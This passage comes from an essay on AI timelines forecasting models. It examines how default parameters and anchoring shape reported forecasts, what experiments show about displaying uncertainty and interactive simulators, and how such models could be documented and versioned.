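Default values can also remain in a forecast that somebody believes is their own. For *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute took Epoch's Direct Approach model and replaced its values for current spending, spending growth and growth in algorithmic efficiency with answers from the institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT. They kept Epoch's values for most of the other inputs.

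| Source of the three inputs | Median year | Model's probability by 2070 | Forecasters' direct answer for 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults | 2036 | 76% | not applicable |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |
| Experts | 2052 | 65% | 16% |

Changing three inputs delayed the median by up to 29 years, so these defaults mattered. But even the superforecasters' version gave a probability fourteen times as high as the one they stated when the institute asked them directly. Much of the model was still Epoch's, including its very subjective parameter for how quickly judges can recognise machine-written text, so the resulting date was not really the forecasters' own. The same was true of Hadshar's run of Cotra's model.

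### Does research on defaults apply to forecasts?

Psychologists and economists have studied defaults mostly in choices such as joining a pension scheme or registering as an organ donor. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. If half of people would otherwise choose an option, an effect of that size raises the share to roughly three quarters. The effect varied a lot between studies. Several found no significant effect, and in two the default reduced uptake. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

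The 0.68 should not be applied to a playground. Employees who ignore a pension form are in fact enrolled, and the researchers rightly count them that way, but a visitor who leaves every slider alone hasn't agreed to anything and may think the model is nonsense. Still, two of the usual reasons for keeping a default seem to apply. Visitors can reasonably treat an author's preset as a recommendation, and replacing it would take a lot of work. The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters by METR's count, and most people have never had to form an opinion about any of them.

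Journalists are in a different position because their readers want to know what the forecasters think. A reporter who entered personal values and quoted the result would be doing the job badly. The default is the most visible candidate for the forecasters' view. The mistake in January was about whose view the default represented, and research on inertia doesn't explain that mistake very well.

Research on *anchoring* bears more directly on what visitors come to believe. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, even when the number is obviously irrelevant. In a well-known 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked participants what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A visitor estimating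 the time horizon an AI needs before it can automate coding will probably give a longer answer if the box already contains 125 years than if it contains one month.

Beliefs about AI may be easy to move in this way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave very different answers depending on how the question was put. Some were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and others for the year in which the milestone would reach a given probability. If the form of a question affects specialists this much, a default value could well affect visitors too, though the survey didn't test that.

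It is also hard to tell anchoring from learning. Lifland moved his own median for AGI to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the group's timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected. He moved it to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to that model, and to 2035 in November after seeing intermediate results from its successor. These may all have been sensible updates, since a model is supposed to change its author's mind. Unlike the wheel, which carried no information about the United Nations, a default date carries some information about AI, so a visitor who moves towards it is not necessarily making an error. But visitors may move by the same amount whether the default came from a measurement or a guess.

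An experiment could separate the effects better than this evidence does. The owners of a playground could show each visitor one of several presets at random, then ask for the visitor's own forecast a week later. They could also show some visitors a preset and tell them it is arbitrary. If those visitors moved towards it as much as others moved towards an author's best guess, anchoring would be the more likely explanation. The AI Futures Project could already make a weaker comparison, because it has used two different defaults and lets people save forecasts. But the news about AI also changed between the two periods, so a difference between the saved forecasts would be hard to attribute to the defaults.

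### What a good default is worth

Leaving the form empty could easily be worse than supplying defaults, because most visitors would have to invent in seconds values that modellers have spent months on. The Direct Approach comparison gives some support for keeping defaults. Epoch based its defaults on research that appeared after the tournament had closed in October 2022, and put the growth of spending on training runs at 34–91% a year. The superforecasters' answers implied 6–11%. By 2023 developers had already spent more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, so keeping Epoch's default would have been wiser than replacing it with the superforecasters' figure.

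Guesses also change the output a lot. In the AI Futures Project's three-parameter web app, Kokotajlo's value of 2 for present coding uplift gives May 2028. Visitors with no particular knowledge who kept his other values would get May 2029 if they guessed 1.2 and December 2027 if they guessed 3, and neither date would be worth quoting.

However, a default is only as good as what the modeller knew when setting it. People who deferred to Davidson's defaults also accepted his growth rates for computing power and algorithms, which were too slow. The AI Futures Model's developers say that only some of their values are based on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Visitors have much better reasons to keep a measured default than to keep a guess, but they need to know which defaults are measured.

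### What a page could show first

Modellers who keep the defaults can still show several authors' presets side by side. The note in *AI 2027* now links to a page whose address names both Kokotajlo and Lifland, apparently to compare their forecasts. In August 2026 their medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart, a disagreement readers would miss if the page showed only one of them. But readers may mistake the gap between these two colleagues for the full range of informed opinion, even though both men use the same program and have worked together for years. A preset from an outside critic would help, if the modellers can find one who accepts the model's structure enough to supply values.

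Asking visitors for their own values before showing any would reduce anchoring, but it would produce the arbitrary answers described above, and some visitors would leave. A compromise is to ask first for one thing that everyone can answer, such as the year by which they think AI will automate coding, and then show the default settings. Visitors would have a record of what they believed beforehand, and could see which parameter they would have to change, and by how much, for the model to produce their date.

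Opening on a distribution would deal with the mismatch between a single run and the simulated median. It would also reach visitors who go straight to the playground and would miss a separate Monte Carlo page, such as the one Epoch AI made for the Full Takeoff Model. But it takes computing time. A new run on the AI Futures website takes about a second, and if most of that second is calculation, a thousand runs in sequence would take about a quarter of an hour. The owners can calculate the distributions for the presets in advance, but a visitor who changes a value would have to wait or settle for fewer runs.

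Fewer runs make the results less stable. The Direct Approach website produced slightly different figures each time, so the institute and Hadshar averaged five attempts. In three of roughly 50 attempts, the site gave a date after 2100, many decades from the usual result. After consulting Epoch, the institute and Hadshar treated these three results as a glitch and left them out. Someone who got one of those results on a first visit could have quoted it in good faith.

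An easier remedy is to keep showing the single run and put the simulated median next to it, with a brief explanation of why they differ. This would have made the most confusing part of the January episode visible, because visitors would have seen two dates for superintelligence at least two years apart.

Labels take almost no effort to add, but the AI Futures website had one and at least four newspapers still got the forecast wrong. Its position may have been part of the problem, because people take screenshots of graphs and copy dates without including a sentence in the corner of the page. A label would be more likely to stay with the graph if the modellers put it inside, for example as a title that reads "One run with Lifland's median parameters". A short tag on each parameter, such as "measured", "survey" or "guess", would show visitors which defaults they have most reason to doubt, but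 someone has to keep the tags up to date. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives two different ranges for Epoch's default growth in algorithmic efficiency (1.6- to 4.5-fold a year in one table and 2.2- to 5.6-fold in another), both next to the same median of 2036. A date on each value would have shown whether Epoch had revised it or someone had copied it wrongly.

Modellers can also highlight the few parameters that matter most, as the AI Futures website does with its five main sliders. This gives visitors a manageable task, but it also makes them less likely to question the parameters in the advanced section, which stay at their defaults. A ranking of parameters by importance also holds only near the settings that the modellers used to calculate it, because the importance of one parameter, such as the required time horizon, can depend on the value of another.

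Even with these changes, reporters would still need one date for a headline, so the modellers could write the sentence they want quoted and put it above the graph. For the December 2025 version, it might have read: "With Lifland's parameters, half of our simulations reach full coding automation by late 2030, but he personally expects it to take until mid-2032." That is too long for a headline, but it includes the forecaster's name, the milestone and the statistic, and it would have been easier to copy correctly than the date on the default graph.

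## Do people understand uncertainty better when they can handle the model?

The owners of AI playgrounds hope that people who change a model's numbers will understand the forecast and its uncertainty better than people who only read the result. Experiments provide good evidence that changing how uncertainty is drawn improves understanding, but much weaker evidence that adding controls does. Few researchers have tested the two changes separately, and apparently nobody has run a controlled experiment on either using AI forecasts.

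### A text that recalculates

An *explorable explanation* is a text whose numbers readers can change, with the consequences updated in the sentences around them. Victor (2011), in *Explorable Explanations*, used the name for his own experiments with such texts. His simplest example concerns Proposition 21, a Californian proposal to add $18 a year to each car's registration bill to pay for state parks. Cars that paid would get in free. A reader who wonders about a different charge can work it out on the page:

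1. The reader drags an underlined number, such as the charge or the percentage of registrations that pay it.
2. The program calculates what the charge would raise, then adds or subtracts the change in admission fees.
3. The next sentence shows the new park budget, followed by whichever of four verdicts fits it. These range from parks that have to close part-time to a yearly surplus.
4. The last sentence shows the new number of visitors.

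For instance, if 25 million cars paid, halving the charge to $9 would cut revenue from $450 million to $225 million and might change the verdict too.

Readers who don't interact with the paragraph can still read it as ordinary text. Victor considers this essential, because most interactive widgets leave users to figure things out alone. AI playgrounds partly meet that standard. They explain many parameters on the page, but their main arguments are in reports and blog posts whose numbers readers can't change.

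Another of his examples shows how handling a model can expose a mistake. A reader who varies the settings of a digital audio filter can see that the textbook formula for its cutoff frequency is only an approximation, and where it fails. The Reddit user who ran the *AI 2027* model with a 15-nanosecond time horizon exposed a problem in a similar way.

In a 2024 postscript, Victor complained that people now use his term for almost any article with interactive pictures. He had meant a written argument whose facts, assumptions and calculations are all visible and editable, so that readers can answer the author by changing the model. Visitors to the AI Futures website can edit the assumptions but not the calculations. Victor's essay gives reasons for the approach and examples of it, but includes no tests with readers.

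### How people misread uncertainty

Someone who has changed an assumption still has to interpret the result, and each of the usual displays invites its own mistakes.

| Display | What it shows | What readers get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interval or error bar | A central value and a range around it | They treat all values in the range as equally likely |
| Density curve or violin plot | How likely each value is, by the height or width of a shape | They misjudge how much of the shape lies beyond a given value |
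| Fan of sample paths | Many simulated histories, drawn as lines on one graph | They give too much weight to a single line |
| Animated single outcomes | One simulated outcome in each frame | They misjudge averages when the outcomes vary a lot |

*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) reviews several of these mistakes and notes that even experts misread error bars. When an error bar sits on top of a solid bar, people also think that values inside the solid bar are more likely than values the same distance above its top. Hurricane maps show the problem with fans. Lace Padilla and colleagues found in 2017 that people expected more damage at a place if one of the simulated storm tracks crossed it. A visitor to an AI forecasting site could react similarly to a single line that reaches superintelligence next year.

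Separate intervals and curves also leave out how quantities are related. Suppose a site draws one bell curve for automated coding, centred four years from now, and one for superintelligence, centred six years from now, each with a standard deviation of three years, and a visitor wants to know the chance that the second will follow the first within a year. If the two dates were independent, the gap would be under a year in 41% of the model's runs, including many in which superintelligence absurdly came first. But a run with fast early progress usually stays fast. With a correlation of 0.95 between the dates, the figure is 15%. The curves look the same in both cases, so no reader could answer the question from them. A fan of sample paths does contain the answer, because each line shows both dates from one run.

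### Watching one outcome at a time

Hullman and colleagues tested the last display in the table, which they call a *hypothetical outcome plot*. They recruited 288 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 96 each to see error bars, violin plots or the animation. All answered questions about chemicals in vials of seawater. Each frame of the animation showed the amounts in one vial as horizontal lines and lasted 0.4 seconds.

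The differences were clearest when participants had to say how often there was more of chemical B than of chemical A. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column shows the error of someone who ignores the chart and always answers 50%.

| Correct answer | Animation | Violin plots | Error bars | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 | 9 |
| 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
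| 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| 85% (correlated amounts) | 10 | 63 | 60 | 35 |

People who saw error bars would have done better on every question if they hadn't looked at the bars. Their answers were so far off that Hullman and colleagues checked their instructions and records for a fault, but found none. They suspect that many participants didn't know how to make a good guess, and that some answered an easier question instead, such as how far apart the averages were.

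In the last row, the static charts omit the correlation, but that omission accounts for less than half of the error. Someone who read the charts perfectly and assumed independence would have answered 59%, 26 points too low.

No display was best for questions about a single chemical. When the amounts varied widely, people who watched the animation misjudged the average by 9.6 units, compared with 4.2 for violin plots and 2.1 for error bars. An interval is therefore a reasonable way to show one arrival date. Animation should help more with comparisons, such as the gap between two milestones or the effect of a policy, and those are often what people most want from a takeoff model.

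The experiment provides little evidence that the controls helped, though. Participants could pause the animation and step through it, and 35% did so on the first screen, but only about 10% did on later ones. How often they used the controls had no significant effect on their errors, so the benefit seems to have come from watching the animation. The questions also suited the animation, because people could count the frames in which B was higher. In 2018 Alex Kale and colleagues reported that such animations also helped untrained people judge trends in ambiguous data, a task closer to reading a forecast.

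People watching an animation can miss rare outcomes. Half the time, participants saw fewer than 90 frames, or about 36 seconds. If a model gives a 1% chance to an extremely fast takeoff, about 41% of visitors who watched 89 runs would never see that outcome. The page would also have to state the probability in words.

Some newer displays address problems that AI forecasters also have. In *Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization With jk-Plots*, Piccolotto, Pahr and colleagues (2026) plot the observations alongside several models that could plausibly have produced them, to show how little can be concluded from a small sample. They demonstrated the display on synthetic data and discussed it with experts, which can't establish that readers make better estimates. The display would suit the 11 time horizon measurements to which titotal fitted two very different curves. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*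 (2026) is about showing statistical variability and qualitative confidence together. Most AI forecasting sites show ranges based on measurements and ranges based on guesses in the same way.

Asking people to predict a result before they see it may help as much as a better chart. Yea-Seul Kim, Katharina Reinecke and Jessica Hullman found in 2017 that people who predicted data and explained it to themselves remembered and understood it better than a control group. A playground could have visitors predict which way a date will move, and roughly how far, before showing the effect of moving a slider. This would take a few seconds, and visitors who predicted wrongly would learn which part of the model they had misunderstood.

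### What climate simulators have taught people

Among tools that researchers have studied with the public, climate simulators are the most similar to AI playgrounds. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) evaluated *World Climate*, an exercise in which participants play delegates to United Nations climate talks. Each delegation pledges an emissions path, and the C-ROADS simulator calculates the resulting warming in about a second. The first pledges typically fall well short of the goal, so the delegates ask why and negotiate again.

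The evaluation covers 2,042 people who attended 39 sessions in eight countries and were asked to fill in surveys before and after. Only 42% gave usable answers. Knowledge, feelings of urgency and hope, and the intention to act all rose, by 0.20 to 0.38 standard deviations.

The most relevant result for other simulators is that the share of participants who understood how carbon dioxide accumulates rose from 33% to 50%. Its concentration keeps rising as long as emissions exceed what oceans and plants absorb, just as a bathtub keeps filling while more water flows in than drains out. Many participants expected the concentration to fall as soon as emissions did, and saw in the simulator that it didn't. The improvement is substantial for an exercise of at most three hours, although half still got it wrong.

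The study had no control group, so the improvement might have been as large after a good lecture. Rooney-Varga and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. They found that people who started in the lowest third gained a lot while those in the highest third gained nothing, and attribute this to a ceiling on the scores. But people with unusually low scores on one survey tend to score closer to average on the next even if they have learned nothing, and only a control group could show how much of the gain this explains. The surveys also didn't ask about the uncertainty of the projections. C-ROADS lets users vary uncertain inputs, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but nobody measured what they learned from doing so.

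Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers*, again compared surveys from before and after, this time with people from governments, companies and charities. They used En-ROADS, a related simulator with sliders for energy and climate policies. Participants could talk with others, unlike someone using a web page alone. According to UMass Lowell, where several of the researchers work, a quarter of the participants interviewed said these conversations had influenced what they learned and planned to do.

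A randomised experiment at the University of Hagen, a German distance-learning university, tested En-ROADS without role-play. The analysis included 249 students, who had eight minutes to find out how to limit warming to 1.5 °C. Three groups used the simulator with different amounts of guidance. The control group studied two screenshots, one of the default settings and one of a solution.

| What the researchers measured | Difference between the groups |
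|---|---|
| Confidence in judging climate policies with such tools | Large, in favour of the simulator |
| Ratings of how well nine factors reduce warming | Differences for seven of the nine |
| Ratings of nine real political proposals | None found |
| Beliefs about climate impacts and urgency | None found |
| Concern, and motivation to act | None found |

Students who had used the simulator felt much better able to tell effective policies from ineffective ones, but they rated the proposals about the same as everyone else. This is worrying if a playground is meant to improve people's judgment. The differences for the seven factors are also less certain than they look. None would pass a strict correction for nine tests, which requires a *p*-value below about 0.006, because the lowest was 0.007. Still, seven results below 0.05 would be unusual by chance.

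The null results don't contradict *World Climate* either. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Every average gain in *World Climate* was smaller than that, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect of the same size.

### Switching the analysis instead of the number

A parameter slider changes a number within one analysis. Researchers also make choices about the analysis itself, such as which data to exclude and how to transform the rest, and several options are often reasonable. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed running the analysis for every reasonable combination of these choices. Five choices with two options each give 32 analyses.

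*Increasing the Transparency of Research Papers with Explorable Multiverse Analyses* (Dragicevic, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) combined this with Victor's idea. In an *explorable multiverse analysis*, readers switch between the options within the paper and see the reported results change. *Re-Evaluating the Efficiency of Physical Visualizations* applies the method to an experiment in which people found information faster with a physical 3D bar chart than with one on a screen. Readers can check whether that conclusion depends on how the analysts handled the data.

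Two modelling choices are enough to make a small multiverse for an AI forecast. Suppose the time horizon is 15 minutes and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years, as in Lifland's original settings. One analyst fits the trend to recent data and gets a doubling time of 4.5 months, while another uses all the data and gets seven months. Each can then assume either steady doublings or doublings that each take 10% less time than the last.

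| Data behind the trend | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Recent data only | 73 months | 37 months |
| All data | 114 months | 57 months |

The claim that the milestone is less than five years away holds in two of the four cells, which shows that it depends on the assumed shape of the trend. This does not mean the claim has a 50% probability, since nobody has argued that the four analyses are equally plausible.

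A slider could easily hide this. With steady doublings, raising the doubling time from four to five months moves the date from 65 to 81 months away. With accelerating doublings, the same change moves it from 33 to 41 months away, so the two ranges don't overlap. Nobody seems to have tested whether visitors mistake the range of a slider for the full uncertainty, but the Hagen students' confidence suggests that it could happen.

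The AI Futures website's menu of three forecasting methods works partly like a multiverse. Showing all three dates together would be better still, because visitors who switch between methods have to remember the previous date, and those who never open the menu see only one.

### How many people touch the controls

Many visitors will see only what is on the screen when they arrive. The Mario Blog quotes Archie Tse, a graphics editor at the New York Times, on why the newspaper was making fewer interactive graphics. He said readers weren't getting to all of the content behind the sliders and tabs because they "just want to scroll".

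Tse's colleague Gregor Aisch is often cited as saying that only 10 to 15% of visitors to an interactive graphic click on anything, a figure from a talk reported by FlowingData, a website about data graphics. Others took this to mean that 85% of readers ignore interactive graphics altogether. Aisch corrected them in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics*. He had measured how many readers clicked a prominent button in a couple of graphics from 2015, and the rest may have studied the graphic carefully without clicking. His figure is too narrow to apply to other websites, but it is a good reason not to hide anything important behind a control.

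Aisch still thinks the controls are worthwhile, because a small group of active readers can help everyone else. His team once made party names and vote shares appear when readers pointed at the bars in a graphic on European elections. Readers checked these labels so closely that the team had to publish a record number of corrections. The outsiders who reran the *AI 2027* code, a tiny share of its readers, checked its forecast in the same way.

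Controls also have drawbacks for users. Matuschak, in *Interaction is a cost center in interface design*, quotes a 2006 essay by Victor, who warned that people can get lost in any software they can navigate, and that changeable settings give them more ways to end up in a bad state. This happens, for example, when a visitor moves six sliders and forgets two of them.

Even people who are willing to use an interactive model may gain nothing from it. Ab Mosca, Alvitta Ottley and Remco Chang reported in 2021 that adding interaction to a static chart did not improve people's answers to a standard probability problem and sometimes made them worse. When lessons use simulations to teach statistics, many learners study the opening screen and change little unless somebody guides them.

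Visitors to AI forecasting sites usually come on purpose, so they may be more likely than newspaper readers to use the sliders. The AI Futures Project could measure how much its visitors use them by counting the requests for new runs that reach its server.

### An experiment with an AI forecast

The results so far suggest an easy change to such a site, which is to add a button that plays simulated futures one after another, with the date of each milestone marked. With a visitor's own settings, 90 futures would take about a minute and a half, far less time than a full distribution. Hullman and colleagues' results make it likely that visitors would judge the gap between milestones better this way, but their participants were judging data about seawater, and opinions about AI may interfere with visitors' judgment.

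To find out whether handling the model helps, an experimenter could randomly assign people to four versions of the same forecast:

- The first group sees static charts.
- The second watches animated outcomes and has no controls.
- The third uses the sliders, with a few tasks to complete.
- The fourth watches recordings of the third group's sessions, one recording per person.

The third and fourth groups would see the same results, so a difference between them would have to come from handling the model. The Hagen experiment couldn't isolate this effect because its control group saw only two settings.

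Everyone would then answer questions that have a correct answer under the model. They might estimate the chance that coding is automated by 2030, or that superintelligence follows within a year, and say which of two parameters moves the date more. One question should be about the model's structure, such as whether any slider setting could represent a sudden halt in chip production. Participants would also rate their confidence. If the slider group were more confident but no more accurate, the sliders would be harmful. A second test a week later, with an unfamiliar model, would show whether people had learned anything they could use elsewhere.

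To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two of the four groups, the experimenter would need about 175 people in each, or 700 in all. This assumes that everyone in the slider group moves the sliders. If only 15% did, as with the New York Times button, and the others learned nothing extra, the average difference would shrink to 0.045 standard deviations and each group would need more than 7,700 people. The experimenter should therefore require participants to use the sliders, and use a real site's records to find out how many visitors move them without being asked.

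## What should be documented, and how should versions be kept?

Anyone who tests a model, whether with volunteers or by reading its code, needs it to stay the same while they work. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* changed while titotal was writing a long critique of it. On 8 June 2025, when most of the critique was written, the AI Futures Project put a new version of the forecast on its website without announcing it. titotal published the critique eleven days later. Most of it described the earlier method, so titotal linked to an archived copy. Eli Lifland, who had made the new version, apologised in a comment under the critique for "quietly updating" the forecast.

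### What the update cost each side

titotal had to add a section about a model that had been public for less than two weeks. The new program had more complicated rules for AI's help with research, but the write-up left most of the added equations and parameters unexplained, so titotal declined to pass judgment on them. Readers got a thorough critique of the old forecast and only first impressions of the new one.

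Having two versions in circulation also gave Lifland and Kokotajlo a plausible reason to skip what turned out to be the most valuable part of titotal's critique. In the same comment, they wrote that they would probably not get to the section on research speed-ups because it mostly concerned the original version, although titotal had pointed out that the original equation was still in the new program. The section contained the backcast from which Lifland later recognised the research speed-up bug.

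*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) otherwise documents the update well. It shows the old and new medians side by side, links to the code changes, and estimates how far each change moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder.

| Change | Time horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for how research effort improves software | 13 months later | 8 months later |
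| Accelerating growth becomes more likely at longer time horizons | 5 later | 1 earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 later | 2 later |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 earlier | 3 earlier |
| New forecast for the number of researchers | none | 4 later |
| New forecast for computing power | none | 2 later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 later | 1 later |
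| All changes together | 18 later | 15 later |

The separate effects add up to 21 and 13 months instead of 18 and 15. Lifland explains that each comes from 5,000 simulations and could be off by a month or two. Few forecasters publish anything this useful about a revision, and it would have helped titotal a great deal if it had come with an announcement.

The dates are less helpful. The note at the top of the page is headed "2025 May 7 update", but the public could not see the new version until June. The website still showed the April forecast in May, so readers may not know which version "the May 2025 forecast" refers to.

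The authors also dated their later edits. In December 2025 they disclosed the research speed-up bug, withdrew an argument, and added a disclaimer that the forecast relied heavily on intuition. But they didn't correct the medians in the page's tables, which still list February 2029 for the updated time horizon method. To get the corrected median of November 2029, which the project published separately, a reader has to find the note about the bug elsewhere on the page and add nine months.

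### Standards from other kinds of modelling

Other fields have had decades of trouble with poorly described models, and some have written standards. The oldest of the four discussed here is the *ODD protocol*, which stands for overview, design concepts and details. Volker Grimm and colleagues published it in 2006 for agent-based models, which simulate many individuals, such as animals or farmers, and their interactions. An author describes the model in a fixed order:

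1. the model's purpose
2. the things it simulates and their variables
3. the order in which the program does each step
4. the design concepts, such as what is random and what individuals can learn
5. the starting state
6. the input data
7. the submodels, with their equations and parameters.

In 2020, Grimm and colleagues revised the protocol to also require authors to name the real-world patterns that a model should reproduce if it is good enough for its purpose. They also added places to explain the reasons for a design, and encouraged authors to link each part of the description to the matching code. For the *AI 2027* model, METR's earlier time horizon measurements would have been an obvious pattern to name, and checking the model against them would have meant running it backwards before publication.

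Many ecologists and social scientists use ODD, a standard outline for describing agent-based models, but following it doesn't guarantee enough detail. According to its own 2020 revision, many ODD descriptions are too thin for anyone to rebuild the model without its code. Marco Janssen reviewed 2,367 articles on agent-based models published from 1990 to 2014 and found that only about 10% made their code available.

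*TRACE* is a record of how a modeller built and tested a model. Ecologists developed it, partly for models that inform regulators about chemicals such as pesticides. One of its eight parts covers checks that the program matches the model's description. A modeller filling in that part for *AI 2027* would have had to look for the RE-Bench fit in the code, where titotal later failed to find it. TRACE also separates how well a model matches the data used to build it from how well it matches independent data. METR's measurements up to early 2025 helped set the doubling time in *AI 2027*, so only later measurements can test the forecast independently.

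TRACE recommends keeping a dated notebook during the work, because modellers forget which tests they ran. Lifland, for example, recalled trying a range for the superexponential rate but wasn't certain. A full TRACE document takes a lot of work, and the evidence that TRACE improves models seems to be mostly modellers' own experience.

Health agencies use economic models to help decide which treatments to pay for. In joint guidance published in 2012, two professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making, ask modelers for a non-technical account of the model's structure, inputs, limitations and funding that anyone can read. They also ask for technical documents detailed enough for experts to evaluate the model and potentially reproduce it, though the model's owner may require a confidentiality agreement before sharing these. Finally, they ask for tests of validity, including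 comparisons of predictions with later events. In 2019, Emma McManus and colleagues still found unclear reporting to be a barrier when they tried to replicate published health economic models.

The *FAIR principles* for research software (2022) adapt an earlier set for data. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Each version of a program should have its own permanent identifier, a clear licence and a record of where it came from, and its description should stay available even if the program disappears. FAIR does not require open code. The software principles are too recent for much evidence of their benefits, but the missing repositories that Samuel and Mietchen found show that code does become unavailable.

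Of the four standards, ODD is the best guide to describing an AI forecasting model, and TRACE is the best guide to recording its tests. The health guidance suits a model with both lay and expert readers, and FAIR covers storage. But all four come from fields where parameters are usually based on a measurement or a published study. In AI forecasting, many parameters are one person's guess, so the record also has to include who made each guess and when.

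### What a complete record holds

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the model is for, the exact event it forecasts, and conditions such as "no government slowdown" |
| Equations | Every rule, in the order in which the program applies it |
| Parameters | Each value or distribution, with its unit, source, date and the person who chose it |
| Known omissions | What the model leaves out, and whether that makes the forecast too early or too late |
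| Tests | What the modeller checked, including checks that failed |
| Software environment and seed | What someone needs to repeat the run |
| Licence | What others may do with the code and the data |
| Output | A dated file with the full distribution for each forecaster |

Parameters take the most work to document. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE has a value, a unit and reasons for nearly every parameter, but its table lists risk aversion as 1.45 while the explanation underneath gives 1.5, so a reader can't tell which value the simulator uses. Having the program and the documentation take their numbers from a single file would prevent this kind of mismatch.

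The record should also mention parameters that depend on each other. After the argument about 15-nanosecond time horizons, Lifland added a note that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also extend the list of probabilities for when accelerating growth begins. He named the parameter and the files that contain it, so users can make the change without searching the program.

Stating which way an omission skews the results is often more useful than giving a long list of omissions. The launch post for *GATE* mentions that the model ignores progress in technologies other than AI, which makes its modeled growth too slow. It also mentions that the model lets software replace people at every task, which makes growth too fast because in practice software would often need robots. A user who disagrees with the results then knows which omission to look at first.

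People often forget to include a licence because the program runs without one. In most countries, publishing code does not by itself give others permission to modify and redistribute it, so a critic who wants to share a corrected version may have to ask the copyright holder first.

### Version numbers, changelogs and archives

A version number is a short name for one exact state of a program. Most modellers already track changes with Git, which gives every saved state a unique code. The author can add a readable label such as "2.0" and print it on every graph. A *changelog* is a dated list of what changed between versions. For a forecast, each entry should give the old and new medians, the effect of each change, and the names of the forecasters who accept the new version. For example, the entry for the June 2025 version would have named only Lifland, because Kokotajlo had not yet reviewed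 that version in depth.

uvafan's *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the code repository for *AI 2027*, has a simpler way of keeping old versions. It puts the original timelines model and the May 2025 update in separate folders. Users enter their parameters in a text file and run either model, which makes the two easy to compare. But someone can still edit a file in the old folder, so the folder's name doesn't guarantee that its contents match what the authors ran in April 2025. A citation should also include the Git commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the files.

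Repositories can also move or disappear. Zenodo, an archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, stores a copy of each release and gives it a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that journals use for articles. It also provides one DOI for all versions. Authors should cite the DOI for the specific version when they quote a date, and the general DOI when they only mention the model.

A web archive is not enough to preserve an interactive model. The archived copy that titotal cited preserved the method's text, but an archived playground usually can't run new settings if the calculation runs on the owner's server. Only the owner can preserve that ability, by archiving the code or keeping the old version online at its own address.

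### A rule for new major versions

Software developers often label each version with three numbers, as in 2.1.3. Under a convention called *semantic versioning*, they raise the first number when a change would break other programs that rely on theirs, the second when they add features without breaking anything, and the third when they fix a bug. This fits forecasting models badly, because people rely on the date a model produces. Fixing the nine-month bug would have raised only the third number.

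The rule below is the author's own suggestion, not an existing standard:

- Raise the first number if the old inputs give a different forecast in the new program, or if the forecast now concerns a different event.
- Raise the second number if only the inputs have changed.
- Keep the version number if a forecaster has changed only their judgment, but give their forecast a new date.

The first condition is easy to test. The modeller keeps the old presets, runs them after every change to the program, and checks whether the median has moved by more than chance can explain. With 5,000 simulations, chance alone can move the median by a month or two.

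A structural change nearly always fails this test. The new rules for research effort in the May 2025 update moved the median of the time horizon method by 13 months, so the update would have become version 2.0. If Lifland had only raised software's share of progress from 50% to 55%, the program would have stayed the same and the result would have been version 1.1. Kokotajlo's one-month shift in August 2026 was a judgment made outside the model, so it would have needed a new date on his forecast but no new version.

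The version number should depend on whether users can still get the old results, rather than on how much the code changed. Lifland replaced the fixed 10% reduction in doubling time with a range. That required new code, but a user can recover the old result by making the range so narrow that it contains only 10%, so on its own the change should be version 1.1. Fixing the research speed-up bug added no features or parameters, but the same inputs gave a later date, so the fix should change the first number of the version.

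| Version under this rule | When the public learned of it | What changed | Lifland's median, time horizon method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | April 2025 | Original model | August 2027 |
| 2.0 | 8 June 2025 | Structure and inputs | February 2029 |
| 3.0 | After titotal's critique | Bug fix | November 2029 |

The August 2026 revision of the AI Futures Model would also be a new major version, because it changed both the rules and the event being forecast. AI Futures Project lists modelling, parameter and code changes separately, so it already collects most of the information needed to apply this rule.

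A model under active development would reach version 9.0 within two years, and readers might rightly take the high number as a sign of instability. A modeller who wants to avoid this impression can combine several changes into one release, which would also give critics longer to examine each version.

### Scoring a forecast

People can judge a forecast fairly only if they know exactly what the forecaster predicted and when. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. With Lifland's parameters, the time horizon method first gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and about 30% after the corrections, so its score depends on which version is judged.

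| Version | Score if it arrives by the end of 2027 | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Original (55%) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Corrected (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 |

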